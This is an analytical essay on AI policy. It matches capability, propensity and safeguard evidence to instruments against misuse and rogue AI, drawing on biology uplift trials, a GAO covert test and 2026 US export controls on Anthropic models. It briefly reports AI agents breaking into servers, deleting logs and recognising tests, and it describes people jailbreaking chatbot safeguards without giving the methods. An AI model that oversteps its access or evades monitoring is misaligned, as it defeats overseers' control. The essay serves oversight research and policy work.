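# Matching AI policy instruments to evidence of what models can do and evidence of what they tend to do

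## Two kinds of evidence and the policy tools each can justify

General-purpose AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write software and answer scientific questions. When connected to the right tools, they can also act as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments and AI companies have adopted rules to keep these models from doing serious harm, and those rules rely on two main kinds of evidence. Capability evidence shows what a model can do when someone instructs, equips or trains it to do so. Propensity evidence shows how often a model does something in given circumstances when it could do otherwise.

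The dangers also divide into misuse and rogue AI. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example when a criminal has a model write the software for an attack on a hospital. In rogue AI, an AI system takes harmful action that neither its developer nor its user asked for or authorised, for example when an agent breaks into a server to get the answer to a puzzle it is meant to solve. "Loss of control" is the wider outcome in which people can no longer stop or correct the system.

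One proposal matches each kind of evidence to its own set of policy tools. On this view, capability evidence supports measures against misuse: access controls (rules about who may use a model), capability thresholds (levels of tested ability at which stated duties begin) and misuse safeguards such as filters and account bans. Propensity evidence supports measures against rogue AI: requirements on alignment (that a model behaves as its developers and users intend), monitoring, and limits on how anyone may run the model. The pairing mostly holds, but this summary leaves out why, which matters whenever someone cites a study of one kind to defend a rule that the proposal pairs with the other.

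### How testers produce the evidence

A driver and her car give an everyday example of each kind. If she is told to go as fast as she can on a closed track, the speed she reaches is capability evidence. How often she breaks the limit on an ordinary road when she is late for work is propensity evidence. If people are hired to steal the car, the time they take is safeguard evidence. For AI models, safeguard evidence is a finding about how well refusals, filters or account checks keep a capability from people who would misuse it.

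Capability testers try to get the best performance they can from a model, since a determined attacker would try to do the same. They write careful prompts, supply software tools, allow many attempts and sometimes train the model further on the task; the field calls this elicitation. They often use a version of the model that answers every request, so that refusals do not hide ability.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a subject can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. To measure propensity, testers put a model in a situation with several possible courses of action, without pushing it towards any of them, and count how often it takes each one over many runs. The resulting frequency is specific to those circumstances, and it can change if the testers reword the instructions or the model recognises that it is being tested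 (evaluation awareness).

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed recipe for producing safeguard evidence. Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents the ways an attacker might use the model. A red team, which the developer pays to break its protections, then tries to get the requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without protections). When a tester does something that would get an ordinary user banned, the evaluators leave the account open but add time to the tester's recorded hours, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The result is a curve for each tester of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

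### The distinction from 2023 to 2026

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides the testing of advanced models into two kinds. One tests whether a model has certain dangerous capabilities. The other, called alignment evaluation, tests whether the model has the propensity to apply its capabilities harmfully. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", which covers breaking out of a local environment, earning money and using the money to run more AI systems.

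Shevlane and colleagues proposed using capability and alignment evaluations in a single risk assessment, rather than setting separate rules for each. The assessment would then inform decisions on training, deployment, reporting and security. They also suggested a shortcut, which was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse, misalignment or both. Such a model would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that it behaves as intended. Under this shortcut, capability evidence alone is enough to raise concern about rogue AI, but resolving that concern requires assurance about the model's behaviour. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be the hardest to build. They noted that a model's statement that it does not mind being shut down is little evidence of how it would behave if it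 had a real opportunity to avoid shutdown.

Later documents kept the scheme and added to it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that estimating how likely a capability is to cause harm requires assessing the system's propensity to use it. It also acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It gives the example of a system that supplied bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the system's release.

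By February 2026, the deployment environment had joined capabilities and propensities as a third factor. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) named three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity. They wrote that capabilities alone are not sufficient. The environmental factors they highlighted were how critical the systems the model interacts with are, its access to resources such as the internet or cloud computing, and its permissions, such as authority to run code or move money. People decide all of these, so rules can readily target them. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) kept the same division, treating propensity as the study of how often and why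 AI systems use capabilities that undermine control.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) presents a conceptual model with separate variables for capability, autonomy, external access, misalignment and weak safeguards. It notes that misuse and the other routes to harm need not involve the same combination of these variables. Writing misuse and rogue AI each as a product of variables shows where they differ.

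### Misuse: three chances multiplied

For harm through misuse, someone has to try, the safeguards have to let that person through, and the model has to make success likelier than it would have been anyway:

*misuse risk = chance that someone tries × chance that safeguards let them through × added chance of success*

The added chance is one measure of uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the best available alternative, such as an internet search. Multiplying the whole by the damage from one success gives the expected harm.

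In this example, with invented numbers, a model has some skill in virology. Over one year, there is a 20% chance that somebody makes a serious attempt with the model, and a 10% chance that the safeguards let that person through. The attempt would succeed 1% of the time without the model and 6% of the time with it, a difference of 5 percentage points. The model therefore raises the yearly chance of a successful attempt by 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

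Identity checks that deter half of the would-be attackers lower the risk from 0.001 to 0.0005. Better filters, which let through 2% instead of 10%, lower it to 0.0002 on their own, as does filtering virology out of the training data if that cuts the added chance from 5 points to 1. Requiring the developer to monitor its own agents for unauthorised behaviour leaves the risk at 0.001, because none of the factors multiplied together depends on what the model does unasked.

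Capability tests estimate how much the model raises the chance of success, and red-teaming estimates the chance of getting past its safeguards. Estimates of the chance that someone tries come from criminal records, intelligence work and history, and tests of the model reveal little about it.

Clymer and colleagues work with a finer version, in which safeguards cost an attacker time instead of simply stopping him or failing to. They write the yearly risk with a given model as

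*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* the damage from a success, *f(t)* the distribution of time that attackers are willing to invest, and *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*. The uplift is *R* with the protected model minus *R* with no AI assistant at all. Safeguards enter by stretching the time axis. If an attacker is willing to spend ten weeks and loses four of them to getting around filters and bans (invented figures again), his chance of success is what six weeks with the unprotected model would have given him.

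Unlike the simple product, this version can help estimate how quickly a developer must respond when safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated what happens when a method for defeating all the safeguards at once becomes public. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, so a developer who could fix or restrict the model within one month would have acted in time. They call the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they concede that this kind of argument is hard to make where a few answers from the model are enough to do great damage.

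### Rogue AI: four chances multiplied

Here no attacker appears. An agent in the course of its work has to meet a situation in which harmful action would pay, in the sense that it would bring the agent closer to finishing its task or to some other goal that training has left it with. "Tempting" is a convenient word for such a situation and implies nothing about feelings. Then:

*rogue-AI risk per run = chance of a tempting situation × chance that the model acts × chance that the action succeeds × chance that nobody stops it*

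"Succeeds" means that the action would work if nobody intervened. Each chance applies given the ones before it.

Suppose, again using invented numbers, that one run in a hundred presents a tempting situation, the model acts in 2% of those situations, the action would work 10% of the time, and human or automated monitors miss 20% of such actions. The probability of an incident in any given run is then 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20, or four in a million. Even at that low rate, a million runs a year would give four incidents.

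Alignment training that cuts the chance of acting from 2% to 0.2% reduces the four incidents to 0.4. Isolating the agent in a computing environment with no route to outside systems might cut the chance of success from 10% to 1%, with the same result. Monitors that miss 5% instead of 20% reduce the four incidents to one. Identity checks on customers don't change the risk of each run. If the checks drove away half the customers, the number of runs and incidents would halve, but a price rise that drove away as many customers would have the same effect.

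This multiplication simplifies real cases. A more skilled model is more likely to succeed and may also be better at evading its monitors, so those two probabilities can rise together. Runs also do not fail independently, because thousands of copies share the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a situation that makes one copy fail may make many fail.

### Which instrument follows from which evidence

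The two products give a rule for matching evidence to instruments. Evidence supports an instrument when the evidence raises one of the chances in a product and the instrument lowers that chance or another in the same product. For example, a study that finds large uplift supports better filters, even though filters don't change the uplift. The remaining chances must also be well above zero, which people easily forget and which the study usually cannot show.

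Capability evidence does much more to justify policies against misuse than policies against rogue AI. In misuse, the intention comes from a person, so regulators can use ordinary knowledge of crime and terrorism to judge whether anyone would try to use a model for harm. No amount of capability testing can show whether a model would act on its own, so for rogue AI regulators also need evidence of how models behave.

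A policy instrument does not match the evidence cited for it if it would not reduce the risk that the evidence shows. Suppose a study finds that agents sometimes delete their own activity logs without being asked, and a legislator cites it to support identity checks on customers. A vetted customer's agents would delete logs just as often. Or suppose that novices plan a poisoning far better with a model's help, and the response is a rule that a human must approve every purchase an agent makes. The rule would not prevent the model from helping, because the novices were typing questions into a chat window, not using an agent to make purchases.

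| Instrument | Route it serves | Chance it lowers in misuse | Chance it lowers in rogue AI | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, staged release, export licences | Misuse | Someone tries | None per run | Capability, safeguard |
| Refusal training, input and output filters, account bans | Misuse | Safeguards let them through | Little, since no harmful request precedes the action | Capability, safeguard |
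| Alignment requirements | Mainly rogue AI | Safeguards let them through, where protection depends on refusal | The model acts | Propensity |
| Isolation, restricted permissions | Mainly rogue AI | Added success, where the attacker needs the model's tools | Tempting situation; the action succeeds | Propensity, with capability |
| Monitoring of actions, human approval | Mainly rogue AI | Some, where monitors also catch a user's harmful aims | Nobody stops it | Propensity |
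| Safety documentation before training continues | Mainly rogue AI | None directly | The model acts; nobody stops it | Propensity, with capability |
| Removing a capability from the model | Both | Added success | The action succeeds | Capability |
| Incident reporting | Both | None directly; improves every estimate | None directly; improves every estimate | Any |
| Independent audits | Both | Whichever the audit finds too high | Whichever the audit finds too high | Any |
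| Liability for harm | Both | Whichever the developer can lower most cheaply | Whichever the developer can lower most cheaply | Any |
| Security of model weights | Both | Safeguards let them through: a thief can strip them off | Nobody stops it: a copy outside the company has no monitor | Capability |

The table omits capability thresholds because they only determine when another instrument takes effect. Compute thresholds do the same, using the amount of training computation as a rough proxy for capability.

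Companies already sort their measures in a similar way. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has separate headings for safeguards against malicious users, safeguards against a misaligned model, and security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, objects that the standards for misuse and misalignment both ask for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which could be said of any level of danger. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after its model Astra neared a critical threshold for cyber capability. It also reported that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, and overhead like this has to be justified even when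 a measure matches the evidence.

Which instruments can apply also depends on where the model runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) assigns sandboxed environments to the research stage, alignment testing and close monitoring to use inside the company, and protection against both misuse and misalignment to public release. Before release there are no outside customers to check or filter, so the measures for the first two stages belong almost entirely to the rogue-AI product. That product first applies during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally, in the company's view, the documents would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and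 nuclear power.

### Two qualifications

Capability is a factor in both products. If a model cannot carry out a harmful action, its chance of success is zero and so is the whole product, however badly the model tends to behave. Safety researchers call this argument an inability case. Google DeepMind relies on it for misuse in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which says that a model without the dangerous capability needs no heightened protection, but that the developer must add explicit safeguards once the model has it. For rogue AI, inability also rules out harm, but having the capability doesn't show that the model will cause harm. In the invented example, raising the chance of success from 10% to 100% increases incidents from four to forty per million runs, but a model that never acts harmfully in a tempting situation causes none at any level of skill. A capability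 finding alone therefore shows only that the incident rate lies between zero and an upper limit that rises with each new model.

An inability case also has to specify the harm, because a model that could not escape everyone's control may still be able to wipe a customer's database. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated the judgement in August. The consensus also singled out models with frontier-level hacking skill, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for continuous study and monitoring. An inability case can therefore hold for total loss of control but fail for breaking into other people's computers.

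The other qualification is that most systems of misuse safeguards rest partly on propensity, because they include refusal training. When a model declines to help a poisoner it could have helped, it shows a tendency that the developer trained into it. Shevlane and colleagues accordingly listed resistance to malicious users among the things that alignment evaluations should look for. Account bans and filters that run as separate programs don't depend on the model's tendencies.

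*Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026), a study of AI assistants in civic debate, states as a formal proposition that a test cannot identify how a model would behave under subtler pressure if it only makes openly manipulative requests and scores every refusal as low risk. Two models can refuse the open requests and earn the same score, then behave differently when a request looks like ordinary advocacy. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues relies partly on the claim that the model behaves in deployment as it did in the evaluation. They give two reasons for this claim. First, a misaligned model would be unlikely to have goals that would be served by helping amateurs make a pathogen. Second, language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive testing. The second reason dates from May 2025 and gets weaker as models improve. The first does not depend on the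 model's skill, and it is the better reason for treating misuse safeguards as mostly a defence against outside attackers.

### What tests can and cannot prove

All this assumes that testers can estimate the chances. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that they can do so only within narrow limits. Tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and protection must cover at least the capabilities they demonstrate. In principle, tests can also assess the misuse risk of an existing model, provided the evaluators are better than any attacker at drawing out its abilities. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to models without refusal training and the freedom to train them further, but they lose these advantages if someone steals or publishes the weights. Barnett and Thiergart thought the evaluations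 of 2024 did not meet this standard in practice.

Tests cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart's best example is the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws known as buffer overflows. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and procedures, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. This problem is manageable for misuse, since evaluators need only find what human attackers could find. But a misaligned model acting by itself might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out. The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities is therefore weakest for rogue AI, where it would be most useful.

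Barnett and Thiergart were even more pessimistic about measuring propensity. The usual method is the honeypot, a staged situation in which a model could do harm and apparently get away with it. A honeypot can reveal misalignment if the model does the harm. If it doesn't, the model may be well aligned, or it may have recognised the test, and Barnett and Thiergart saw no approach, even a theoretical one, for telling which. Researchers have since begun to build a theory of propensity measurement, as in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), though the first traits they measured were mild ones such as risk aversion and introversion. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scored the available studies for validity and found only weak plausibility for loss of control. It attributed this to immature evaluation science and warned against reading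 the result as a finding of low risk.

A positive finding of either kind can support a new rule, but a negative finding is a poor reason to lift one, especially when the risk is rogue AI. Consistent with this, Barnett and Thiergart recommend outside audits with the same access to models that developers have, conservative red lines at which development halts, layered security for model weights, continuous monitoring for signs of misalignment, and research. Most of these work without a trustworthy measure of propensity.

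Policymakers could give up on measuring propensities and require developers to remove dangerous capabilities or restrict access to them. Removal makes both misuse and rogue AI less likely to succeed, and it does not require knowing what the model would otherwise have done. Restricting customers' access, through a filter or a programme for vetted users, addresses misuse but leaves the capability in the model. The model can still use it in any run where the restriction does not apply, including the developer's own research. Protecting against rogue AI requires restricting the model itself through isolation and limited permissions.

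Removal raises the upper-bound problem again, because a developer who claims to have removed a capability has to prove that the model lacks it. Removal also suits some capabilities far better than others. Few customers need detailed knowledge of a dangerous pathogen, so a developer could probably leave it out of the training data without losing much. Developers are unlikely to remove the ability to find flaws in software, which programmers and security teams use daily, or the ability to plan over many steps, which makes agents useful. For models with those skills, a regulator needs either an estimate of what they tend to do, however rough, or limits on permissions and isolation strict enough to hold if the estimate is wrong.

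## Studies of AI help with biological weapons and attack planning

Whether a developer should remove dangerous biology from a model, or put filters around the model, depends on how much the model would help someone make a weapon. Scores on biology questions are easy to collect but don't measure that help, which is called uplift. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who use the model with people who work without it, and in biology these studies eventually need laboratory work.

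### From question sets to the laboratory

The cheapest tests are question sets. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a typical group of them, which Meta ran before publishing the weights of a programming model. Some are public, such as LAB-Bench, which covers the scientific literature, laboratory protocols and DNA sequences. Others are private and more directly relevant to biological weapons, with questions on virology and human pathogens. Meta's model scored at or below the level of three open models already available, and the company concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of a biological attack.

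That conclusion is narrow, because a model that gives attackers little beyond what they can get from models already available for download might still be dangerous, and so might those other models. Meta also assumed that attackers would not be experts in developing language models, so its testers did not retrain the model to bring out harmful abilities, though anyone who downloads the weights is free to do so. Meta tested for misaligned tendencies separately.

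Question sets also don't test how well a user can work with the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write many of the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Earlier studies with human participants mostly had them plan a protocol or look up information, not do laboratory work. The few public studies that did include laboratory work were very small or very short.

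### The trial of 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial. For eight weeks, from June to August 2025, 153 people worked without guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Their five tasks together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The core sequence of tasks was cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

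The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, so the trial measured help that a product with classifiers might have blocked.

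Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence, against five in the internet group.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval, where reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence completed | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture completed | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture completed, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Core sequence, estimate from all tasks pooled | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
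| Typical task, estimate from all tasks pooled | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Nine completions are too few to support firm conclusions, including the conclusion that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

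The researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that people with AI succeeded at a typical task about 1.4 times as often as people without it, but the interval around that estimate runs from a lower success rate to a much higher one. The model gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The researchers added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Other results also favored the AI group, which was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

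The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. In molecular cloning, they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials. As a result, although the AI group placed its first orders sooner, it was no more likely to order the right items. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

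Some of these weaknesses may not last. Hong and colleagues note that newer models built for biology make fewer errors with sequences, and that users are becoming more practised. Participants had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only in the trial's last weeks. The trial therefore probably underestimates how much later models could help. It also overestimates how far a novice would get in practice, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. They warn against using their result to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

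### Safeguards adopted before the evidence was in

In July 2025, while the novices were still at work, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as "High" in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of such help and called the decision a precaution. The agent's safeguards included training to refuse dangerous requests, always-on classifiers, and action against offending accounts.

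Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. Roughly, CB-1 covers serious help with known weapons and CB-2 covers help with new ones that could do far more damage. In its 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, the company places models at CB-1 but not at CB-2. Its safeguards at CB-1 include classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. (Meta's CB1 and CB2 are different levels with nearly the same names.)

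These safeguards all lower one factor in the misuse product, the chance that an attacker gets through. Their value also depends on another factor, how much AI adds to the attacker's chance of success, which the trial left uncertain. Applying the pooled ratio for the core sequence to the 6.6% success rate without AI gives an estimated success rate of 8.7% with AI, with a range of 4.6% to 15.5%. On that estimate, the effect of AI could be anywhere from a 2-percentage-point decrease in the chance of success to a 9-point increase. A real attacker, without a stocked laboratory, would start with a much lower chance of success, but the range of possible effects would be just as skewed towards an increase.

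A filter that stops nine in ten attackers removes nine-tenths of the risk the models add, whatever the size of that risk. If the models add none, the filter only inconveniences some biologists, but its benefit far outweighs that inconvenience if they raise an attacker's chance of success by several percentage points and a successful attack could start an epidemic. OpenAI could therefore conclude that the filter was worthwhile without knowing how much risk the models add, so precaution was a sound reason for using it.

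Precaution of this kind needs some evidence of danger, or it has no stopping point. Tests cannot set an upper bound on a model's abilities, as Barnett and Thiergart argued, so a developer that acted whenever it could not rule out a danger would have to place every model above every threshold. In 2025 there was some evidence. Hong and colleagues cite benchmarks on which leading models already outperformed experts at developing and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Those results were a reason to suspect uplift, though the trial later showed that such scores are poor predictors of what a novice achieves at the bench.

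Precaution also justifies filters better than it justifies withholding a model, because filters affect a small share of customers and a developer can loosen them later. Withholding a general-purpose model from everyone because it might help a few novices would sacrifice far more for the same uncertain benefit. A developer should still state what result would persuade it to relax its filters. The trial doesn't justify relaxing them, since its interval still includes a more than twofold effect.

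The trial also offers little reassurance about CB-2. A new weapon would more likely come from trained scientists, and Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more out of a model because they can judge its answers and ask better questions. Anthropic's finding that a model falls short of CB-2 therefore has to rest on other tests.

### The covert test of four chatbots

To measure uplift, the trial used models without safety classifiers. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested products with their safeguards in place and used no comparison group. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked the office how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* in November 2026.

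GAO's investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, they randomly assigned two of the chatbots a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage.

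All four platforms supplied information that could help with an attack, including targets and methods, each in less than 12 hours. On every platform, the requests set off safeguards such as refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. GAO reported that its investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques, which it has not disclosed. The investigators then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

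GAO judged the plans largely viable, but they contained mistakes. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, one proposed date did not match any scheduled event, and some maps were inaccurate. Investigators did not test every instruction, and they did not claim that a real attack would succeed.

The four companies replied in writing, and all said that their products had improved since the test. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* summarises the letters:

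- Anthropic objected that GAO had no baseline without a model and so had not measured uplift. It added that it layers its protections because it assumes that any single one can fail.
- Google pointed to its testing before launch and to its policy against dangerous uses.
- OpenAI identified three responses that fell short of its policies and said that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts behind them.
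- SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, said that GAO had used paid US accounts, which it treats as lower risk than free or foreign ones.

OpenAI's recheck is only somewhat reassuring. The company reran the requests that had produced 325 responses, and IBTimes UK notes that GAO's report contains no independent check of the outcome. The investigators had also developed their prompts on the older model. An attacker facing the new model would try new prompts, so its refusal of the old ones shows only that the known gaps have closed. SpaceXAI's reply is an odd defence, because a terrorist could also pay for a US account.

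This is mainly evidence about safeguards. The investigators tested whether an ordinary user could get dangerous information out of a protected product, and in all four cases they succeeded. One success refutes a claim that the safeguards hold, but estimating how often they fail takes many more trials. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms. The method by Clymer and colleagues calls for a curve from each of several testers, but GAO has a single point for each chatbot, somewhere below 12 hours.

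GAO did make one claim about uplift. It acknowledged that the details "were not novel" but said the chatbots had finished in hours what could have taken weeks or months, in a passage quoted by CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. Saving that much time would matter because some attackers give up when a plan takes too long.

GAO's investigators did not time anyone working without AI. IBTimes UK reports that GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together, so the chatbots did not do all the work in those 12 hours. A second team with the same scenarios and deadline but only a search engine would have provided a baseline.

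Hassan, who was due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, responded by promising an early hearing on AI and calling for legislation. According to IBTimes UK, she asked for stronger safeguards before release, regular updates, and reports to law enforcement when users appear to be breaking the law. All three fit the evidence, because stronger safeguards and regular updates would make it harder for an attacker to bypass a model's protections, and the prospect of being reported to the police may deter some people from trying.

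### How these results become evidence of rogue AI

In both studies, people decided what to attempt and instructed the models. Press coverage has still presented findings of this kind as examples of AI out of control. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* lists bioterrorism first among the threats. The biological examples under that heading are people asking chatbots how to make weapons and researchers using Claude for questionable experiments with viruses. The article also states that chatbots "cannot autonomously create a biological weapon".

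The rest of the list is similar. It includes hackers who directed groups of AI agents, developers who used Claude to write software for attack drones, and an advertising agency that filled fake news sites with AI-written articles. Some of these agents worked with little supervision, but towards goals that their users had set. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic banned the accounts of the hackers and the drone developers. Banning accounts is a sensible response to misuse, but it would make no sense if the agents had acted against their users' wishes.

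Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* begins its account of the GAO test with OpenAI's models "going rogue" and intruding on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It presents the intrusion and the test as parts of one trend that calls for government intervention, although the chatbots in GAO's test initially refused to help and complied only after investigators worked around the refusals.

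Comments by Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, fit either reading. He said that the products are "not fully in the control of the companies" operating them, and FedScoop reports that he brought up the film *Terminator*. He was clearer in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, where he said "This isn't AI coming for us" and described AI that makes it easier for people to harm each other.

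To get from either study to a conclusion about rogue AI, an argument needs a further premise:

1. A model can help a person make a weapon or plan an attack.
2. The model would take steps towards such an attack without anyone asking it to.
3. Therefore the model might carry out or arrange an attack of its own accord.

The laboratory trial and the covert test provide evidence about the first statement but not the second, which would require propensity evidence. Even a model with a harmful propensity would need a way to act in the physical world, such as an automated laboratory or a person willing to follow its instructions. The novices in the trial could do the physical work and had a stocked laboratory, but about 19 in 20 of those with AI still failed to complete the core sequence.

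A better argument for a connection is that GAO's investigators got these chatbots to comply with requests that developers had trained them to refuse, so developers evidently cannot make a model's behaviour fully reliable. If training models to refuse dangerous requests can fail, training them not to cause harm on their own initiative might fail too, which is a fair reason to doubt alignment training in general. But the refusals failed because a person was working to defeat them, and rogue AI involves no such person. GAO's test therefore cannot show whether a chatbot, easy to trick or not, would do something harmful by itself, such as deleting a customer's files to finish a task sooner.

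A legislator who accepts the argument without its second premise is likely to choose the wrong rule. For example, a law might require developers to show that their models never act against their users' wishes. A model could meet that standard and still answer a terrorist's questions, because that user wants the answers. Isolating the model from outside systems would not help either, since the user would still have the information. Broader alignment rules could require the model to refuse malicious users, but GAO's investigators got around refusals, so the law would also need to require filters and account checks that work even when the model fails to refuse.

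The trial's 5.2% and 6.6% describe how novices fared in a laboratory when they asked for help. They don't show what an agent with access to a company's servers would do unasked. Someone who cited them as proof that fears of rogue AI are overblown, and argued for looser controls on agents, would be making the same mistake in the other direction.

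## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in response to a report that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it shut the model off for everyone. By comparison, a senator promised hearings after GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of four chatbots. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model.

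### From a closed programme to a worldwide shutdown

An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. From April 2026 Anthropic let only vetted companies and government bodies use it, about 150 of them by AInauten's count. This programme, Project Glasswing, aimed to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. InfoQ (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

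On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class.

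Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Before launch, its own staff, outside companies and the US and UK governments spent thousands of hours testing the model for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of harmful uses. A person close to the company said the US government had approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

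The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) noted, Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models for all users.

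An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model would have to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

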